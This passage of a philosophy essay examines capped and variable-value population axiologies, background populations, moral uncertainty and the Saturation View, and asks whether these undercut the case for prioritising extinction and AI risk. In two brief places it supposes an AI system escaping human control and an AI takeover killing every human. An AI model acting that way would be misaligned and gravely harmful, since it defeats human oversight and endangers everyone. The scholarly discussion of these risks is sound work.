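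Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in the published version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general theorem of this kind. As the background grows, variable-value views come to agree with a critical-level view, on which a life contributes its welfare minus a fixed threshold, in this case the average welfare of the background. If one group of people ranks above another on the critical-level view, it also does so on a variable-value view once the background is big enough. The views also come to agree about the relative sizes of differences in value. They credit Carl Shulman with sketching a very similar argument, without the formal results, in a 2014 blog post.

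The theorem holds because adding people changes both the average welfare and g, the function of population size. When g is close to its cap, adding people barely raises it. In the working formula, the effect on g is inversely proportional to the square of the background population's size, while the effect on the average is inversely proportional to the size itself. With a large enough background, only the effect on the average matters, and it is proportional to how many people are added and how far their welfare is above or below the background average.

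No single population size is large enough for all variable-value views to begin following their critical-level counterparts, because a variable-value view can stay as close as one likes to the total view up to any given size.

Tarsney and Thomas estimate the actual background population from Earth's past. They assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. If mammals count in proportion to their lifespans and the number of neurons in their cortex, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, the mammal figure falls to about 10^13, which is still about a thousand times the present human population.

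Many of these animals lived briefly, so their average lifetime welfare may be close to zero. If it is zero, the working formula gives the forgone future a value of F(N + K)/(N + F + K), measured in lives at the future average. The next table applies this to Tarsney and Thomas's estimates, with K = 10^10. They expect a future of 10^17 people if humanity keeps its present size until Earth becomes uninhabitable.

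| Background population | Loss if F = 10^17 | Loss if F = 10^32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (weighted mammals) | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| 6.6 × 10^17 (mammals) | 8.7 × 10^16 | 6.6 × 10^17 |
| 5 × 10^20 (vertebrates) | almost 10^17 | 5 × 10^20 |

The background population has in effect replaced K as the limit, so a cap of 10 billion human lives makes very little difference once hundreds of quadrillions of dead mammals are counted.

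The 2024 article calculates the consequences for existential catastrophe only on the average view. It assumes a current generation of 10^10 people, 10^17 future people with twice the average welfare, a background population with an average welfare of zero, and a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. With no background population, cutting the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion is worth two-billionths of the current generation's welfare. This rises to about four-millionths with a background population of 10^13, and to 2 per cent with one of 10^20. The last figure is practically the same as on the critical-level view.

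The 2020 working paper extends part of this analysis to variable-value views. If such a view assigns positive value to the whole history in which humanity survives, it prefers survival whenever the average view does, and accepts at least as large a sacrifice to secure survival as the average view does. But the paper leaves open how variable-value views should evaluate risks, rather than outcomes that are certain.

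These comparisons are relative. A large background population also reduces the weight of any benefit to existing people. With 6.6 × 10^17 mammals in the background and K = 10^10, that weight is about 1.5 × 10^−8. Survival can therefore matter far more than anything else we could do for people's welfare and still make little difference to the value of the world as a whole.

The background's average welfare also determines whether survival is good at all. Many wild species produce huge numbers of offspring, almost all of which die before they can reproduce, and some writers conclude that most wild animals have lives worse than nothing. Mogensen calls the arguments for this far from conclusive, but points out that if the background average is negative, the critical level is negative too, so survival could be desirable even if future lives were on average not worth living. For instance, if past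 mammals averaged −1, a future of 10^17 people at −0.5 would raise the average, and extinction would be a great loss according to the formula.

Parfit and most other population ethicists find this sort of implication very implausible. Non-philosophers' judgements are less settled. Mogensen reports that when he and colleagues asked them to compare concrete populations, they tended to think it good to add lives with negative welfare if doing so raised the average. They tended to think it undesirable when asked about the same thing in the abstract.

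Life elsewhere could change the result again. Tarsney and Thomas note that the whole universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, nearly all of them are in the background. They regard this as speculative, and say the average welfare of such civilisations could be anything from very low to very high. If their members are about as well off as our descendants would be, q is close to 1 and our extinction would cause almost no loss. Mogensen adds that we see no sign of other civilisations, although there may be 10^20 Earth-like planets in the observable universe and most of them are older than Earth. Complex animals might be common and technological species very rare, in which case wild animals would make up most of the background everywhere.

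One could avoid all this by applying the view only to beings in our causal future, meaning those our choices can affect. That would bring back the cap. If the only existing people who counted were the 8 billion alive now, the loss at q = 1 and K = 10^10 would again be about 10 billion average lives. The restriction would also make the ancient Egyptians irrelevant. Tarsney and Thomas object that it gives up the idea that we have reason to make the world better, since an act could improve our causal future while making the world as a whole worse.

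They also show that the restriction can put people with identical values in conflict. Suppose Ann and, later, Bob both want the highest average welfare in their own causal futures. Ann must create either one person at 0, who will be dead before Bob chooses, or one person at −1, who will live afterwards. Bob must then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob will ignore that life and create the one at 6, giving Ann an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob will create the three at 5, because three good lives offset the −1 more than one does, and her average will be 3.5. So she creates the person at −1, even though both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives averages of 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Bob.

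The restriction may not remove the background anyway. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10^12 mammals and 10^14 vertebrates will live in the wild over the next century, and that most of our choices will hardly change the number at each level of welfare. Human extinction would change those numbers more than most events, but the animals that would exist at the same level of welfare with or without extinction would still be background.

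## Does the cap undercut the case for prioritising AI risk?

A low cap defeats the claim that even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost everything else, but it is compatible with the more modest claim that reducing the risk is very important. The modest claim may be enough to justify prioritising AI risk for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly likely and that safety work can make it noticeably less so.

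### What a small reduction in risk is worth

If people are counted timelessly and future people are as well off on average as past ones, the future lost to extinction is worth at most K average lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by p is therefore worth at most pK average lives. The table compares this bound with the total view's figure for a future of 10^32 people.

| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Upper bound if K = 10^10 (average lives) | Total view (average lives) |
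|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10^8 | 10^30 |
| 1 in a million | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 10^20 |

Under this cap, someone who could either save one person's life or lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion should save the life. On the total view, the same reduction is worth more than ten billion times as much as saving everyone now alive. Even under the cap, lowering the risk by a whole percentage point is worth up to 100 million lives, which is more than almost any other project could offer. If 10,000 people working on AI safety together achieved that reduction, each person's share would be worth up to 10,000 lives.

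The deaths of the 8 billion people now alive count separately. If extinction deprived each of them of half a lifetime's welfare, that would add 4 billion average lives to the loss, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth another 40 million.

These figures weight benefits to existing people as if humanity were about to end. But people would enjoy most of these benefits whether or not humanity survived, and if 10^32 more people follow, timeless counting gives the benefits almost no weight. With this adjustment, a reduction in extinction risk is worth about pK divided by the current probability of extinction. If that probability is 10 per cent, the cap's figures all become ten times larger, but a one-in-a-trillion reduction is still worth only a tenth of a life.

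The arithmetic is the same for an asteroid, a pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. The case for prioritising AI depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much work can reduce that risk. An AI catastrophe may also differ in what it leaves behind. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on whether preventing existential catastrophe should be the sole priority, notes that an AI takeover could kill every human without ending the civilisation that humans started. If the AI systems had welfare, they would count as part of the future population. Under the working formula, 10^32 successors with an average welfare of zero would bring the average for all of history close to zero, which is worse than leaving no successors.

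### Beckstead's case against an early cap

Beckstead (2013) argues in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that diminishing value gives little reason to doubt the title's claim. A cap that takes effect only after hundreds of trillions of years would not change present priorities, so a critic needs a cap that humanity would reach early. Beckstead starts from the philosopher Larry Temkin's capped model of value, but Temkin himself rejects using it to limit the value of future generations.

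To test an early cap, Beckstead imagines that our descendants have flourished for 100 trillion years and can settle one last planet, where civilisation would continue for another billion years. Suppose 10 billion people have been alive at any time, each living for a century. With K = 10^10, the working formula implies that the people then alive should each give up at most about nine hours of life so that 10^17 more people can live. An early cap also makes it almost worthless for our descendants to flourish for another 10^80 years, in a more extreme case where they discover that they could.

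Beckstead admits that the last planet seems less important after 100 trillion years than it would after one billion, as a cap implies. But he suspects this reflects a habit of thinking in proportions. In one experiment, people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. His suspicion is reasonable, but it also applies to his own cases. If huge numbers distort our judgement about the last planet, they may also distort our conviction that 10^80 more years would matter greatly.

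A defender of the cap might let it rise with the length of time humanity could last. Beckstead replies that the value of a history would then depend on options nobody took. Two civilisations could flourish for the same 100 trillion years, and one history would be worse merely because its civilisation could have chosen to continue for longer.

In another case, closer to present decisions, world leaders have agreed to fund a system for deflecting asteroids. Scientists then discover that an earlier civilisation, now out of reach, planted life on Earth and that its many members had wonderful lives. On a capped view, this discovery makes the system matter much less. If those earlier people were better off than our descendants will be, the working formula would even favour cancelling a system that cost nothing, as it would with any large background population that was better off.

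Beckstead also argues that a world near its cap has almost nothing to gain from another good period but may have much to lose from a bad one. A capped view would then imply that we should not settle the last planet, even if the settlers' prospects were superb. The working formula avoids this by also limiting the badness of suffering, which is the other horn of Parfit's dilemma about bad lives.

Some views make each further good period worth less but set no limit on the total. These views only slightly weaken the case for prioritising the far future, unless the weight of later lives falls close to zero. If every life kept at least 1 per cent of its original weight, 10^32 lives would still count for at least as much as 10^30 lives at full weight.

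So a low cap has some of its least believable implications about extinction, which is the subject a critic of the astronomical-waste argument wants to apply it to. This is a serious problem for a low cap, but it does not show that the total view is correct. Beckstead accepts that every theory in this area has some implausible implication, and he recommends spreading one's confidence across the available solutions to the puzzle behind the Repugnant Conclusion.

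### How much weight to give the total view

Dividing one's confidence among several theories of population ethics can restore most of the stakes that the cap removes. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, examine a rule that treats uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts. For each theory, one multiplies the difference in value between two options by one's confidence in the theory. One then adds up the results and chooses the option that does better overall.

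As the future population grows, the amount at stake in extinction grows without limit on the total view but stays below a fixed bound on Hurka's and Ng's views. For a large enough future, the total view therefore decides the matter, however little confidence one has in it. (Strictly, the deciding theory is a blend of the total view and any critical-level views one takes seriously, and a high enough critical level could reverse the verdict.)

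Someone who divides their confidence between the total and average views, and applies this rule to adding one more person, moves towards the total view as the population grows. Hurka and Ng wanted the opposite, and their views move towards the average view as the population grows.

In one example, Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a theory that counts only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people a century, and that giving up 0.1 per cent of everyone's lifetime welfare would lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice's net gain on the total view is 99 times its net loss on the rival theory, so the sacrifice is better overall if one's confidence in the total view is more than about 1 per cent of one's confidence in the rival.

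The same method applies to the cap. If the theories assign the same value to benefiting an existing person, then with 1 per cent confidence in the total view, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in extinction risk is worth about 10^18 lives, regardless of the level of the cap.

However, it is unclear why the theories should share that unit. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare 50 with sixteen at welfare 25. The larger group is better by 200 on the total view, and the smaller is better by 25 on the average view, so with equal confidence in each view, the larger group ranks higher. Multiplying all the average view's values by a million would reverse this result without changing which outcomes are better on that view, or by what ratio.

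One alternative is to scale the theories so that each assigns the same difference in value between an empty future and the best attainable one. If the best attainable future has 10^32 lives, the one-in-a-trillion reduction is then worth about 0.01 lives, almost exactly what it is worth under the cap alone. The answer ranges from 10^18 lives to 0.01 lives depending on how the theories are scaled, and there is no agreed method for choosing the scale. Greaves and Ord conclude that on approaches of this second type, it is an open question whether the total view would dominate in practice.

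Another objection is that the rule gives extreme theories too much influence. Nobody should set cats on fire because of a minuscule chance that doing so is fantastically good. Greaves and Ord reply that an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1 per cent confidence in the total view or its critical-level relatives, so acting on that confidence is more like insuring a house. But they grant that one could reasonably reject the rule because of these results. The rule also implies a close relative of the Repugnant Conclusion for anyone with the slightest confidence in the total view, which will be unwelcome to people who adopted a cap to avoid that conclusion.

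The insurance comparison is fair for a risk reduction of one in 100,000, and more so for a reduction of one percentage point. It is much weaker for one in a trillion, where the probability is tiny even before we account for moral uncertainty. Moral uncertainty therefore gives good support to the claim that extinction risk is very important, but much less to the claim about minute reductions.

### Survival or a better future

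A cap arguably favours preventing extinction over improving the future. If value has a low upper limit, almost any decent civilisation that survives will come close to it, leaving little to improve. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this with a peaceful society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people. By common-sense standards, it does not seem worth accepting a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of any better future, even though about 10^22 star systems may be within reach.

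The paper nevertheless rejects the argument. For the argument to work, the cap would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that we have not already approached it. The working formula shows that this range is narrow. With K = 10^10, the 100 billion people who have already lived bring the value of history to 91 per cent of the cap, and survival at the same average welfare could raise that value by only another 10 per cent.

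If goodness is capped but badness is not, a chance of more than about one in 10^22 that someone fills the accessible universe with suffering could make survival bad in expectation. If different groups divide up space, some may create terrible things while others create good ones, so surviving futures could still differ greatly in value.

The argument also assumes a limit on total value. Hurka's simpler principle and Ng's theory limit only how much value a larger population can add, and average welfare still counts in full.

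In the paper's example, a world government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make the future 5 per cent less valuable. On the total view, the loss is about five times the gain. If the 5 per cent is a fall in average welfare from its past level, then on the working formula, with K = 10^10 and a vast future, the loss is about 55 times the gain, because survival adds so little. Someone who accepts this kind of cap therefore has particular reason to care about what a surviving civilisation is like. According to the paper, lasting influences on that civilisation might include the goals of the first AI systems with human-level abilities and the legal status of digital minds.

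In *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, Beckstead makes a related argument that does not depend on the value of creating people. Giving N future people better lives is N times as important as doing so for one. The working formula agrees whenever the population is fixed, because every life in it has the same weight. If 10^32 people were certain to live, raising their welfare by 1 per cent would be worth 10^30 average lives, under any cap. (An appreciable risk of extinction would bring the bound back, because benefits to existing people would count for far more if nobody came after them.)

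### A limit on each kind of life

Variable-value views reduce the weight of an extra life no matter how different it is from the others. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, proposes that only near-duplicates should lose value. It starts from the intuition that a world of varied, excellent lives is better than one with the same number of copies of the best life.

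The draft describes a map of all possible kinds of experience. Each good experience adds light, in proportion to its welfare, to its own place on the map and to places nearby. As light accumulates, brightness rises ever more slowly and approaches a maximum. Bad experiences have a separate map, and a world's value is the total brightness of the good map minus that of the bad one.

A toy version of the Saturation View uses the function x/(x + 1), so 1 unit of light gives a brightness of 0.5 and 3 units give 0.75. The working formula, KN/(N + K), is this function with x = N/K, multiplied by K, so its curve has the same shape. But the formula applies the curve once to the whole population, while the Saturation View applies it separately at each place on the map.

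The map as a whole has a maximum brightness, so the view rules out bets on tiny probabilities of enormous value. In the toy version, 1 unit of light at a single place is worth 0.5 if it is certain, while a 40 per cent chance of any amount there, however large, is worth less than 0.4. More generally, a certain outcome of value B is better than any gamble that yields nothing if it fails and whose chance of success is below B divided by the maximum.

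However, the maximum can be extremely high. By default, the draft treats value as almost proportional to welfare until very similar experiences become very numerous. In its example, reaching half the limit for one kind of experience might take 10^36 copies. If we apply the toy curve to whole lives, 10^32 identical lives would then keep 99.99 per cent of their full value, and varied lives would keep even more. Extinction would be almost as great a loss as on the total view, and a one-in-a-trillion reduction in its probability would still be worth about 10^20 lives. This is an inference from the draft's assumptions, and MacAskill does not draw it.

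The view also makes distant populations less of a problem. Ancient or alien lives affect the value of ours only if they are similar to ours, and the effect is noticeable only if there are a great many of them. The view also does not imply that survival is nearly enough. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill says that the best future is a very narrow target. Even a joyful and diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were broadly human and none were like those of AIs or aliens.

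The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to valuing variety in itself, because replacing identical best lives with varied ones makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that the same principle would rule out any value in art or nature beyond their benefits to individuals, and that most of us would want variety within our own lives. *The Reified Referent* supports Thornley's objection, arguing that a pattern nobody may ever experience cannot matter in itself. The objection is strong for anyone who thinks that only effects on individuals matter, but Hurka's and Ng's views already conflict with that idea because they count some additions of good lives as bad.

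Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that the map is fitted to moral intuitions instead of independent facts. The draft acknowledges this. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the map, and it defends this assumption partly on the grounds that it gives the right result.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter raises another problem, which is that in an infinite universe every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times. In that case nothing we do, including murder, would change the value of the world. The draft concedes this for the simplest version of the view, but suggests using infinitely small numbers so that each additional good experience still counts as a tiny improvement.

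MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the view concerns suffering. If the badness of suffering also has a limit, then in a world that already contains enough of it, adding any amount of similar suffering along with one barely good life can be better than adding nothing. If its badness has no limit, tiny probabilities of even greater suffering can again outweigh a nearly certain utopia. He leans towards a limit so high that the first problem would arise only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-identical sufferers, though he accepts that the problem would remain in principle.
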